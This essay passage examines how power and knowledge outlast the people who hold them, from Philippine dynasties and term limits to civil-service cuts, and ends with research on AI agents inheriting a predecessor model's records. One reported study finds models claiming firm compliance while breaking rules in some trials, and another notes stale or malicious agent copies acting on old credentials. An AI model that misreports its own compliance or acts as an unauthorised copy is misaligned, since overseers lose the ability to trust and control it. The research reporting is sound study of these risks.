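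This advantage is not universal. British MPs who narrowly won re-election were no more likely than those who narrowly lost to found or continue a dynasty, even in the nineteenth century. In the US Congress, the share of members with a relative who had served before them fell from 11 per cent before the Civil War to 7 per cent after 1966.

### Philippine families under term limits

The 1987 constitution of the Philippines, written after the fall of the dictator Ferdinand Marcos, was meant to weaken political families. It limited members of the House of Representatives, governors and mayors to three consecutive three-year terms. It also banned political dynasties "as may be defined by law". But Querubin (2013), in *Political Reform and Elite Persistence*, noted that Congress, where dynasties were strong, had not passed a definition in 23 years.

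Families soon got around the term limits. Marcos's son Ferdinand Jr. was governor of Ilocos Norte, and Marcos's daughter Imee represented part of the province in Congress, until both reached their limits in 2007. Ferdinand Jr. then won Imee's seat, and a cousin became governor. In 2010 Ferdinand Jr. moved to the Senate, and his mother, Imelda, took over his seat in Congress. Ferdinand Jr. won the presidency in 2022.

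To find out whether such cases were typical, Querubin collected results for congressional and governors' elections from 1946 to 2007 and matched candidates' surnames within each province. Surnames are a better guide to family ties in the Philippines than in most countries, because a Spanish governor assigned different surnames to different towns in 1849. Querubin compared politicians in their third term with those in their second. Neither group faced a term limit before Marcos declared martial law in 1972, but after 1987 only those in their third term did.

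The term limits forced individuals out of their seats, but the effect fell by about half when Querubin counted a relative's victory as keeping the seat. When he also counted moves to other high offices, he found no statistically significant effect on whether the family stayed in power. Of the 83 congressmen who reached the limit in 1998, 36 handed their seats directly to a relative. Some relatives were "benchwarmers" who held the seat for a single term until the former holder could return.

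The limits may still have affected families. Using a different comparison group, Querubin found a significant effect on congressmen's families, about half as large as the effect on individuals, but he trusted this estimate less because the group included first-term members. The country also changed in other ways between 1972 and 1987.

Term limits may even have helped some families. Strong challengers tended to wait for a vacant seat, which left sitting politicians safer in their early terms. Families also brought in members who might otherwise have stayed out of politics. Labonne, Parsa and Querubin (2020) found in *Political Dynasties, Term Limits and Female Political Representation* that term limits could account for about two-thirds of the jump in the share of women mayors between 1995 and 1998. This effect came entirely from relatives of departing mayors. Women in these families were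 three times as likely as men to serve one term and then step aside.

*Term Limits and Political Dynasties in the Philippines* examines whether term limits created the dynasties. They probably did not, since powerful families dominated many provinces long before 1987, but they did push some families to spread across more offices. Kyoto Review's *The Staying Power of Dynastic Politicians in the Philippines* also links the families' success to kinship. Candidates from families at the centre of local kinship networks tend to win, and term limits do not affect those networks. This weakens any claim that office alone made these families powerful, although Querubin found in earlier work that narrow winners of a first election were four times as likely as narrow losers to have relatives in office later.

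### Whether ambition runs in families

The evidence from Congress most strongly supports the claim that extra time in office gave families something that helped relatives win, though nobody knows whether it was mainly contacts, money or a well-known name. Succession also changes who gets the chance to hold power. Under primogeniture, birth order decides who inherits, while a Filipino mayor may choose the relative most likely to give the job back.

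None of these studies measured how much anyone wanted power. Dal Bó and colleagues thought it unlikely that a longer career in Congress raises relatives' chances of entering Congress by giving them a vocation for politics, because members from political families were less likely to have held a lower office first. But someone with a famous name can skip the lower offices. These members were also more likely to enter Congress through the Senate, which suggests that they had an easier path rather than weaker ambition. An heir under primogeniture receives the throne whether or not he wants it, and a benchwarmer who willingly leaves after three years may be following a family agreement more than her own wishes.

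### Asking lords for their warrant

Rulers have sometimes questioned the powers that families had inherited. When Edward I returned to England in 1274, he sent commissioners to ask local juries which royal rights lords had taken over. Many lords ran their own courts, hanged thieves on their own gallows or collected fines for bad bread and ale. From 1278 his travelling judges required anyone claiming such a right to explain by what warrant (*quo warranto*) he held it.

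A family's best defence of a right against the king's lawyers was a royal charter that named it. Many families had no charter and argued instead that they had long used the right. The lawyers replied that a right taken from the king still belonged to him, however long a family had exercised it. Chief Justice Roberts made a similar argument about the branches of government in 2026. One chronicler tells of an earl who showed a rusty sword and claimed that his ancestors had won their lands with it alongside William the Conqueror. The story is probably a legend, but it illustrates the lords' objection to having to produce a document for rights everyone knew they had.

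Judges left many of these cases undecided. After some judges began to reject claims based on long use, lords protested, and Edward compromised in 1290. A family that could show it had used a right continuously since before 1189, when Richard I became king, could keep the right, and the Crown would confirm it in writing. Edward ended the general inquiries in 1294, as he went to war with France.

Few lords lost much. The compromise made old seizures safer, since a family that had taken a right before 1189 now had the king's confirmation. But Edward got lords to accept that these rights came from the Crown, and someone who seized a new one would have had trouble justifying it to the judges. Nobody could ask the king for his own warrant, though, and a king could use the procedure to extend his own power. In 1683 Charles II used it to take away the City of London's charter, which gave him control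 over who held office there. Parliament restored the charter after his brother James II lost the throne.

### A power lost because nobody used it

The British monarch lost the power to refuse bills, though no inquiry or statute removed it. A bill still needs royal assent to become law, and William III refused several in the 1690s. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse one, in March 1708. The bill would have organised a militia in Scotland, and her ministers advised her to refuse it after news that a French fleet was heading there with a rival claimant to the throne.

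Nobody decided that British monarchs would stop refusing bills. Ministers came to depend on a majority in the House of Commons, so they could usually stop a bill they disliked before it reached the monarch. Monarchs also found other ways to resist. In 1801 George III's opposition to letting Catholics sit in Parliament led the prime minister, William Pitt, to resign, and no bill reached the king. The longer monarchs went without refusing a bill, the harder a refusal became to justify. When George V considered refusing Irish Home Rule in 1913, Prime Minister H. H. Asquith answered that no monarch had refused a bill for two hundred years. The king gave his assent in 1914. He had inherited the legal power to refuse, but also a long practice of not using it, much as a president inherits the practice of using force.

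Other royal powers survived because ministers took them over. In 1999 the Labour MP Tam Dalyell proposed a bill to require Parliament's approval for military action against Iraq. Because the bill affected a royal prerogative, Parliament needed the Queen's consent to debate it, and she withheld consent on her ministers' advice. The government decided how to use the prerogative, though it still formally belonged to the Crown.

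A monarch who tries to revive a disused power can lose it altogether. In 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg announced that he could not in conscience approve a law on euthanasia. The country's politicians amended the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval, and the euthanasia law took effect in 2009.

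## How much accumulated power survives when the people are replaced

When people leave a court, ministry or political family, the power they gained for it may stay or leave with them. Weber expected permanent staff to have an advantage over a temporary chief. If he was right, replacing only some people should move power to those who stay, or to the files and rules that newcomers must rely on. Governments have in effect tested this idea by limiting legislators' terms, replacing municipal staff after elections and cutting the civil service. An organisation may also lose what its people knew without anyone else becoming more powerful.

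### A simulation of rules that outlast the people who improve them

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation whose *code*, meaning its shared procedures and accepted beliefs, can improve even while its members keep leaving. The simulated world consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. For every fact, the code and each of the 50 members have a belief of 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. Members start with random beliefs, and the code starts at 0 for every fact.

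In each period, the program applies four rules:

1. Members learn from the code. Where the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's opinion with probability p1.
2. The program finds the members who are right about more facts than the code is.
3. The code learns from this better-informed group. If most of the group disagree with the code about a fact, the code adopts their opinion with probability 1 − (1 − p2)^k. Here k is the number of people in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree with it.
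4. Each member leaves with probability p3, and a newcomer with random beliefs takes the vacant place.

For example, suppose that p2 is 0.5 and that four of the five better-informed members disagree with the code about a fact. Then k is 3, and the code has an 87.5 per cent chance of changing. Members never check their beliefs against the facts, so they copy the code's mistakes as readily as its correct beliefs.

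If nobody leaves, the members and the code eventually agree about everything, and learning stops even if some of the shared beliefs are wrong. The code can learn only from people who disagree with it. When members copy the code quickly, the disagreement disappears sooner and more mistakes usually remain.

Turnover makes the average member less knowledgeable, because newcomers know less than the people they replace. If members learn slowly, the code becomes less accurate as more people leave. If they learn quickly, moderate turnover makes the code more accurate, because newcomers bring opinions that established members have already given up.

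Suppose the code is right about 20 facts and wrong about 10. A newcomer soon copies most of it but keeps two correct beliefs of her own about facts that the code has wrong. She is now right about 22 facts, so her beliefs can improve the code. Once the code has changed, the correction remains after she leaves, and later recruits will copy it. An established member who agrees with the code about everything probably knows more than the average newcomer, but his beliefs cannot improve it.

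March also ran a version in which each fact had a 2 per cent chance of changing each period. Without turnover, the code improved at first and then got worse until it was no more accurate than guesswork. When each member had a 10 per cent chance of leaving each period, the code stayed moderately accurate. At that rate, only about 6 of the original 50 members would remain after 20 periods, and almost certainly none after 100. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* adds more features of real organisations to the simulation and again finds that low turnover helps.

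March modelled knowledge, which differs from power in several ways. A belief enters his code because the people who hold it are right about more things than the code is, but a claim to power can enter an office's files, justified or not, because nobody stopped it. Nobody in the simulation gains from a false belief, but a president gains when his lawyers read his powers broadly. March's newcomers also arrive with random opinions. He warned that turnover would be much less useful if an organisation recruited people who already thought like it, and an office that chooses its own staff may well do that.

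March concluded that in a changing world, turnover helps the organisation, but each person does better by staying while others come and go. He therefore expected people to seek secure posts for themselves and to restrict them for everyone else.

The simulation also assumes, generously, that the code can hold everything worth knowing and never loses an entry by accident. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, relaxed the first assumption by adding *tacit* knowledge, which people have but cannot write down, and let members learn directly from one another. A skill that nobody can write down survives only if someone who has it teaches a colleague before leaving.

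### How fast organisations forget

Economists have tried to measure how quickly an organisation loses what it learned by doing a job. They often use a formula of this kind:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of knowledge at the end of month t, q(t) is that month's output, which adds to the stock, and λ is the share of last month's stock that the organisation still has. If the organisation stops producing, the stock shrinks to λ times its size every month. If it produces the same amount every month, the stock grows towards q ÷ (1 − λ), the level at which the monthly loss equals the monthly gain.

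| Share kept each month (λ) | Left after a year without production | Largest stock with steady production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 3% | 4 months' output |
| 0.85 | 14% | about 7 months' output |
| 0.95 | 54% | 20 months' output |
| 1 | 100% | no limit |

Small differences in λ therefore have large effects over time. An organisation that keeps 95 per cent of its knowledge each month still has more than half after a year, while one that keeps 75 per cent has almost none. If λ is below 1, steady work builds the stock of knowledge only up to a limit. In these terms, Higgs's ratchet claim is that governments' emergency powers have a λ close to 1.

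The best-known estimates of how quickly organisations lose knowledge come from the American yards that built Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels, during the Second World War. The yards needed far fewer hours of work per ship as they gained experience. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated how much a yard's productivity depended on its recent and its older output. They concluded that knowledge decayed by about 15 to 25 per cent a month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post that draws on César Hidalgo's 2025 book *The Infinite Alphabet*.

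Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records from the National Archives to account for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship will need more hours for a while, and a researcher who does not know about the switch may mistake this for forgetting. Thompson found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier researchers had, and concluded that they "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's rate as 3 to 6 per cent a month and says that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6 per cent, but at 3 per cent the yard would still have 69 per cent of its knowledge.

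An influential study found forgetting at the aircraft maker Lockheed. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes how Gerald Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, economists who had analysed costs at its rival McDonnell Douglas, asked whether workers really forget when production slows or whether something else disrupts the assembly line. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2009) studied ambulance companies and tried to separate the loss from staff who left from the loss among staff who stayed but lost their skills. Both contributed, so keeping the same people does not by itself preserve what they know, because they also need to use it.

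An office's assets probably decay at different rates. A statute does not weaken from a month of disuse, and President Roosevelt could still cite the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 in 1933. Skill, contacts and trust are more like the shipyards' knowledge, because an office loses them when people leave or fall out of practice. The British monarch's power to refuse bills also faded through disuse, although that took generations and depended more on other people's expectations than on anyone's memory. These comparisons are rough, and nobody has estimated λ for power.

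### What American legislators lost to term limits

In the early 1990s, 21 American states limited how long people could serve in the state legislature. Supporters hoped to replace career politicians with ordinary citizens. The limits began to force legislators out in 1996, and courts or legislatures in six of the states eventually removed the limits. Carey, Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 to compare states with and without limits (*The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, 2006).

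Term limits hardly changed what kind of person served. The researcher Lynda Powell told the University of Rochester that newcomers in states with and without limits did not differ in education, income, age, race, gender, occupation or ideology. Politicians who reached their limit often ran for another office, much as Filipino politicians did. Moncrief, Niemi and Powell (2004), in *Time, Term Limits, and Turnover*, found that members in states with limits were especially likely to move between the two chambers. A state senator with eight years in the lower house is already experienced, so the reform replaced fewer experienced people than its supporters intended.

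Term limits did change what legislators did and who had influence. Members spent less time keeping in touch with constituents, helping them with individual problems and winning money for local projects, but as much time as before on campaigning and fundraising. Carey and colleagues also found that governors and the bureaucracy gained power over legislation, while majority party leaders and committee chairs lost it. Leaders probably lost influence because they could no longer promise or threaten anything beyond the next few years. A committee chair who has served only a few years has had less time to learn a subject such as school finance, while the officials advising the governor may have worked on it for decades.

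This is the best support in these cases for the view that power moves to those who stay, but the surveys record what legislators believe about influence, and a new member may overrate the governor because she has only just discovered how much he does. Thad Kousser's *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* (2005) compares the budgets that governors proposed with those that legislatures passed, so its evidence does not depend on anyone's opinion. Kousser found that legislatures changed the proposals less after term limits took effect, which agrees with the surveys.

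The governors' gain does not fit the idea neatly. Most American governors also face term limits, often of two four-year terms, and many leave about as soon as the legislators do, so they cannot have gained by staying longer. A better explanation is that a governor directs departments whose permanent staff prepare the budget and know its history, and that one governor can decide faster than a hundred legislators. In that case, the governor benefits from the civil servants' long tenure as long as they work for him.

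The evidence about the legislature's own staff is weaker. *Term Limits in State Legislatures* (2000), by Carey, Niemi and Powell, used an earlier survey of nearly 3,000 legislators and reported that power seemed to move to governors and "possibly legislative staffers". They collected the data when the limits were just beginning to take effect, so it mostly reflects what people did in anticipation. They also concluded that the limits had considerably less effect than supporters had predicted. In some places, staff could hardly have gained power because they were leaving too. The measure that California's voters passed in 1990 to adopt term limits also cut the legislature's spending on itself by more than a third, and many experienced staff left.

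Critics of term limits often predicted that lobbyists would benefit most, since lobbyists have no term limits and can offer information to inexperienced members. Some early studies reported that interest groups gained. Christopher Mooney, who examined lobbying in states with and without limits, found that lobbyists also had to work harder, because the members they knew kept leaving. When a committee chair left, a lobbyist who had spent fifteen years befriending the chair lost most of the value of that friendship, but any knowledge of the subject was still useful to the next chair.

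Legislators may also lose influence because they make less effort. Fouirnaies and Hall (2018) used records of about 780,000 bills and more than 16 million individual votes to follow some 6,000 legislators in states with term limits, comparing each legislator's behavior before and after re-election became impossible. In their last permitted term, legislators sponsored fewer bills, did less in committee and missed more votes. The effects were largest among those who never ran for anything again, which suggests that legislators had been working partly to impress voters. Some of the executive's gain may therefore come from this drop in effort, which has little to do with how much permanent officials know.

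California's voters relaxed their legislative term limits in 2012 so that a member could serve all twelve allowed years in one chamber, and Michigan's voters made a similar change in 2022. Members now have more time to learn, but chairs and party leaders can also build up influence again.

### Brazilian cities that replaced the staff as well

Term limits remove politicians but usually leave the permanent staff in place. In many Brazilian municipalities, a new mayor can also replace much of the staff, so nobody may be left to inherit the advantage that Weber described. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) studies the effects of a change in the mayor's party by comparing municipalities where the governing party barely lost with those where it barely won, the method Dal Bó and colleagues used to study the families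 of American congressmen.

In several public services, new parties brought in new managers and ordinary staff within months. In an earlier paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, the same economists found that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher where the party had changed. Municipal schools in those towns also replaced more of their staff, and their pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of this size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to roughly the 47th or 48th percentile. The loss is small for each pupil, but it affects municipal schools across a whole town.

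Local schools that the municipality did not run showed no such fall, so a town-wide problem, such as a closed factory, is unlikely to explain the result. The comparison cannot separate the effect of losing staff from the effects of other changes a new mayor makes to municipal schools, such as to their budgets. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023) reproduced the main results with only minor computational differences.

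In a 2018 presentation, Akhtari and colleagues gave a reason to expect the opposite. Replacing staff might break up an entrenched, self-serving group, and that benefit might outweigh the loss of skills specific to the organisation. The test scores suggest that the benefit did not outweigh the loss in these schools. However, the study measures the quality of a public service, and a town may reasonably accept some disruption to remove officials who steal.

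Replacing a politician does not always strengthen the permanent staff. In this case, the power to appoint people stayed with the mayor's office. Each new mayor could use it to replace the last one's choices, and no permanent staff gained power over the mayor. Each change left schools with less experience, which weakened the municipality's ability to teach.

In *Turnover*, Toral used a similar comparison of close races and found that the disruption can begin before the new mayor takes office. Mayors who had just lost dismissed temporary employees and hired more civil servants, and health services declined. Brazilian civil servants are hard to dismiss after a probationary period, so a departing mayor can leave behind employees his successor cannot easily remove. But he may hire them for other reasons, such as rewarding supporters or filling posts that the law requires.

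### The cuts to the American civil service in 2025 and 2026

A new American president normally replaces about 4,000 political appointees and leaves more than two million career employees in place. In 2025 President Trump's administration set out to shrink the career workforce. It offered employees pay until the end of September if they agreed to resign, and about 154,000 accepted. It also dismissed recent recruits and closed or halved some agencies. According to Scott Kupor, the director of the federal Office of Personnel Management, about 317,000 employees left during 2025 and about 68,000 joined.

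Some agencies soon found they needed people they had just dismissed. In February 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, fired roughly 300 recent recruits and reversed most of the dismissals within days. Managers had trouble contacting some of the dismissed staff because the agency had already closed their work email accounts. The National Weather Service lost more than 500 people and later got permission to hire up to 450. New forecasters can use the same instruments and records as their predecessors, but they will need time to learn how storms behave over a particular valley.

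The Internal Revenue Service's workforce fell 26 per cent in the first half of 2025, from about 102,000 employees to fewer than 76,000, according to Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, whose office represents taxpayers inside the service. The service kept its legal powers to audit people and demand documents, but it had fewer trained staff to use them. The Department of Education cut its statistical centre from about 100 employees to three, which threatened the collection of data that later officials and researchers would need to judge the department's work.

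These are clear losses of capacity, though nobody can yet put a single figure on them. The administration chose which agencies to cut, so the agencies it spared are not a fair comparison. Supporters of the cuts also argue that some of the work was unnecessary, and counting departures cannot settle that. Requests for dismissed people to return are better evidence of a mistake, because managers in the same administration had concluded that they could not do without those people.

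Newcomers also gained power by getting access to files. On his first day in office, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency, a temporary team that Elon Musk effectively led. Its staff sought access to payment, personnel and benefit records across the government, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court let them use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. Unlike the amateur chief in Weber's account, they did not have to wait for officials to tell them what the files contained.

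Musk's team still needed officials to explain the data, because it had obtained the records without the knowledge that long-serving staff used to interpret them. In February 2025 Musk publicised figures that appeared to show millions of people over 100 in the Social Security database, and suggested that this might be enormous fraud. The agency's acting head, Leland Dudek, explained that many old records had no date of death and that the people in them were not necessarily receiving benefits. By November 2025 Kupor was saying that the team no longer existed as a centralised organisation.

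Power over the civil service moved upwards. The administration closed the United States Agency for International Development as an independent agency in July 2025 and gave its remaining work to the State Department. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management issued a rule that lets the president move an estimated 50,000 career posts with influence over policy into a category with less protection from dismissal. By the end of June, *Trump v. Slaughter* had given him similar control over the heads of many independent agencies. Career officials who fear dismissal are less likely to insist on a procedure that their chief dislikes, even if they know the files better.

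The federal cuts therefore affected civil servants in nearly the opposite way to state term limits. Under term limits, state officials kept their jobs while legislators left, and the governors they served gained influence. The federal cuts left political leaders in place but took away officials' jobs or job protections, which gave the president more direct control over a government that could do less. The next president will inherit the authority to dismiss these officials unless Congress, a court or the new administration removes it. The new administration will also inherit a tax service that has to train new auditors before it can fully use its powers.

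## What a new AI model takes over from its predecessor's records

When a company replaces the model behind an AI agent, the change of holder is more complete than any in the American civil service in 2025. The old version stops working, and no colleague stays to train the new one. The new version knows its predecessor's work only from what it can read. Musk's team was in a similar position when it opened the Social Security records without the staff who knew what a missing date of death meant.

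What the new version can read is the agent's external state. Suppose a company has an agent that buys office supplies, and it switches to a newer model in June. Several things will probably still be there in July:

- Standing instructions that people at the company wrote, such as a description of the agent's job and a rule against spending more than $500 without approval.
- Notes that the old version wrote for later use, such as a warning that one supplier always delivers late.
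- Logs of the old version's searches, messages and purchases, sometimes with the reasoning it wrote out along the way.
- Code, such as a script the old version wrote to reorder paper every Monday.

The instructions, notes and logs can affect what the new version does only if it reads them. The script will keep ordering paper even if the new version never looks at it, much as a statute still applies when a new official hasn't read it.

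These records may be wrong. In March's simulation, the organisation's code learned only from people who were right more often than it was, but an agent can write down a mistake as easily as a fact, and the next version will read both.

### Treating the records as the agent

An AI agent can outlast many model versions if its designers define it by the parts they keep. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines a long-lived agent as an identity, a memory and a body of software. The identity is a file recording the agent's name, relationships and values, the memory includes unfinished tasks, and the body consists of code, prompts, tools and policies. The model can be replaced, and so can the computer, the chat application and the *harness*, the program that runs the model and its tools. Under this definition, a company that replaces all four still has the same agent,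 much as Elizabeth I's lawyers thought the Crown was the same after Edward VI died.

The definition doesn't settle which copy is in charge when someone copies the files onto two computers. Both copies have the same name and memories, and both may answer the same customer. Monarchies solved this problem with rules of succession. Zhao and Zhao separate having the records from having the authority to act on them. When an agent moves, the software stops the old copy from taking on work and raises a counter that records which copy is in charge. It then saves the agent's state, checks it, loads it in the new place, and lets the new copy act once the checks have passed. If the old copy starts running again later, cooperating programs ignore it because its number is outdated, but a malicious copy with its own working passwords could still act.

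They tried this on an agent that was in use. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back, then changed both its model and its harness, from GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and finally moved its conversations from Slack to Telegram. The identity and memory records, the software revision and 22 old task numbers came through unchanged. In a separate series, Codex began a small sum, a system called Muse continued it, and Codex received the result. All five ordinary round trips worked at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs done entirely in Codex. They also killed one Muse process mid-task, and its replacement finished the work from the saved state.

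The tasks were simple, and a person supervised the Muse series. The tests show that an agent's files can survive a change of model, which is the purpose of the design. Zhao and Zhao do not claim that the agent behaves the same way afterwards. They also warn that keeping an agent's identity does not make every goal in its memory safe or authorised.

### How a new model picks up old habits

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, examined behaviour directly by giving agents tasks that ran over several sessions, each depending on the earlier ones. In the shopping task, an agent bought six compatible products, one per session, on a shared budget. In the travel task, it added people to a group trip one at a time, and each newcomer had requests that referred to the others' plans, such as joining someone for dinner. In the web search task, it answered a chain of questions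 that built up to a difficult one.

After about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the sessions, the researchers replaced the model with a different one. The new model received the full history, including the reasoning the old model had written for itself. The four models were Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in a small and a large version (4 billion and 27 billion weights), Google's Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers ran swaps in both directions within three pairs: small Qwen and large Qwen, small Qwen and DeepSeek, and large Qwen and Gemma.

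To find out how far a habit had passed from the old model to the new one, they calculated a shift:

shift = (v(X→Y) − v(Y)) ÷ (v(X) − v(Y))

Here v(X) and v(Y) are the averages for some measurable habit when the old model X and the new model Y each work from their own history, and v(X→Y) is the average for Y after it inherits X's history. A shift of 0 means the new model behaved as it would have with its own history, and a shift of 1 means it behaved like the old model.

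For example, the small Qwen averaged 3.82 words per shopping query, and the large one averaged 8.18. When the small model inherited the large one's history, the shift was 0.94, so its queries averaged about 3.82 + 0.94 × (8.18 − 3.82) = 7.9 words. When the large model inherited the small one's history, the shift was 0.85, so its queries averaged about 4.5 words.

Some of the inherited habits affected how carefully the model worked. The large Qwen used words such as "verify" or "check" in 32 per cent of its reasoning steps, compared with 25 per cent for the small one. After the large model inherited the small one's history, its rate fell to almost exactly the small model's rate. It also mentioned the budget less often. An operator who upgrades to a more careful model may therefore lose some of the extra care by giving it the old model's history.

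None of this changed any weights. A language model produces text that fits its input, so a history full of short queries makes another short query more likely. The habit is in the record, so a model that never sees the record does not acquire it. A new clerk who picked up an office's ways would keep them even after the files were gone.

Choi and colleagues also tried giving the new model less of the old model's record. In one version, they deleted the old model's reasoning but kept its actions and their results. In another, the large Qwen wrote a summary of each past session. The table shows the percentage of the remaining sessions that the new model completed successfully, averaged across the three tasks.

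| Old model → new model | Complete history | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Qwen → large Qwen | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Small Qwen → DeepSeek | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Large Qwen → small Qwen | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek → small Qwen | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

In most upgrades, a stronger model takes over from a weaker one, as in the first two rows. In those rows, the summaries helped, but the stronger model still did worse than when it had handled every session itself. A weaker model did much better with a stronger model's complete history, but its score fell by about half when it received a summary instead.

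Summaries weakened the habits but did not always remove them. When the small Qwen received summaries of the large one's work, the shift in query length fell from 0.94 to −0.17, meaning its queries were slightly shorter than usual. When the large Qwen received summaries of the small one's work, the shift was still 0.46.

A new model might do worse after inheriting a weaker model's history simply because it inherits bad purchases. To check this, the researchers compared only runs where the two histories had the same successes and failures in every earlier session. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. But two histories with matching scores can still differ in what the agent bought or planned, so the comparison does not prove that habits caused the change in scores.

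In an additional test on physics problems, DeepSeek improved by 7.9 points when it inherited the small Qwen's history. DeepSeek reached its length limit while still reasoning, and so gave no answer, in 15.2 per cent of sessions with its own history and 6.3 per cent with the inherited one. The weaker model's example may have made DeepSeek less prone to reasoning for too long, much as March's newcomers could improve an organisation despite knowing less.

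The study is a limited guide to real upgrades because none of the swaps was from a model to its direct successor, and the researchers ran each one only once. They also kept the old model's reasoning across sessions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not reveal the raw reasoning of their main commercial models, so Choi and colleagues could not test them. An agent that keeps only brief notes would probably pass on weaker habits than the study found.

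### What the writer leaves out

Notes can also fail to pass on information the old version had. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested this with 48 invented histories and 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so a model could not have learned them in training. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each wrote a memory of every history, then answered the questions from its own memory and from the other's.

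The researchers compared free-form notes with fixed-format records, in which a model fills in set fields such as a project's name and deadline.

| Type of memory | Model answering | Accuracy with its own memory | Accuracy with the other model's memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed format | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed format | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

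Qwen lost 13.3 points when it had to rely on Llama's notes, while Llama gained 9.9 points from Qwen's. The average effect of changing models was close to zero only because the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. The difference came mostly from what each model had written down, since a new model cannot recover a fact that its predecessor left out. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 per cent of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's, which were slightly longer, kept 64.5 per cent.

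Records in the fixed format barely depended on which model wrote them. But Goyal and Ray designed the format to suit the histories they had invented. A company that chooses the fields in advance may later find that no field covers, for example, a promise someone made to a supplier.

They also tried to repair bad notes by having the new model rewrite them. Without the original history, the new model never recovered 90 per cent of the accuracy it had with its own notes. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, while Llama never did because it hit its output limit before finishing. Keeping the complete log lets a new version check its predecessor's account, as a minister can by reading the file herself, but it also means keeping any private information the log contains.

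A new version may fail to find a record that still exists. Many agents search their memory by turning each passage into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and looking for passages whose numbers resemble those of the question. If the company changes the program that produces the numbers, the old lists no longer match the new ones. In the study, converting the whole memory to a better program raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but converting half of it added only 5 points. The agent kept answering and reported no error, so an operator might not notice the problem. Morstein Marx's archivists faced a similar problem with documents that were in the building but that nobody could find.

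### Why the same records affect one model and not another

Even a complete record has no effect unless the model acts on it. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave identical records to three models from different companies: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The records began with a *persona*, a description of the agent's character, as an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, followed by three short memories of times the agent had refused to cut corners. In one, it had declined a manager's request to skip a verification step.

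In each trial, the researchers first asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then described a case from one of 12 regulated fields and asked it to choose from several options. Finally, they challenged its choice, and another model judged whether its final answer followed the rules. They ran 5,760 trials, testing three models on 96 cases under four conditions, with five repetitions of each combination. Two of the conditions used identical records, to measure how much the results varied by chance. A third left out the persona and memories, and the fourth kept them and added a paragraph.

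| Model | Followed the rules with the records | Effect of the records (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 97.1% | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek | 94.5% | +1.2 |
| GLM | 93.8% | −0.2 |

Only Gemma's change was clearly larger than chance. Without the records, Gemma followed the rules less often than GLM did with them, but with the records it followed them more often than any other model. No model showed a clear difference when the agent was also told, in an added paragraph, that its underlying system had changed but its values had not.

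The judge also rated all three models' initial commitment to comply as strong or absolute in every trial, with or without the persona and memories. Yet with those records in place, the models broke the rules in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of trials. An operator who installed any of the three as a replacement and asked whether it still followed company policy would have been told that it did.

Kang and colleagues suggest that GLM and DeepSeek's decisions depended mostly on their own weights. Companies train their models differently, so the same text may influence one model more than another. Gemma may also have had more room to improve, since it was slightly less compliant than the others without the records. The experiment does not separate these explanations. In human offices, the effect of records also depends on who reads them, since a timid Secretary-General may not use an inherited procedure.

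The effects were small, and the questions were multiple-choice. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, whereas an agent in use would accumulate its own. They compared models from rival companies, and a new version of the same model might react more like its predecessor. The results still count against the view that an agent's records fix its behaviour whatever the model, and against the view that a new model entirely replaces the old behaviour.

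### Memories against instructions

Operators usually write an agent's standing instructions, but the agent writes much of its own memory, and the two may push its behavior in different directions. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) studied this in a simulated society of fifty agents. Each agent had its own persona and wrote its own memory, and the agents posted and exchanged messages on three invented platforms. The researchers added one agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and later swapped its memories with those of ordinary agents.

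Across twenty such exchanges, an ordinary agent that received the authoritarian agent's memories but kept its own persona moved about 60 per cent of the way towards the authoritarian agent's scores on a set of personality tests. Swapping the personas and leaving the memories in place had a slightly smaller effect.

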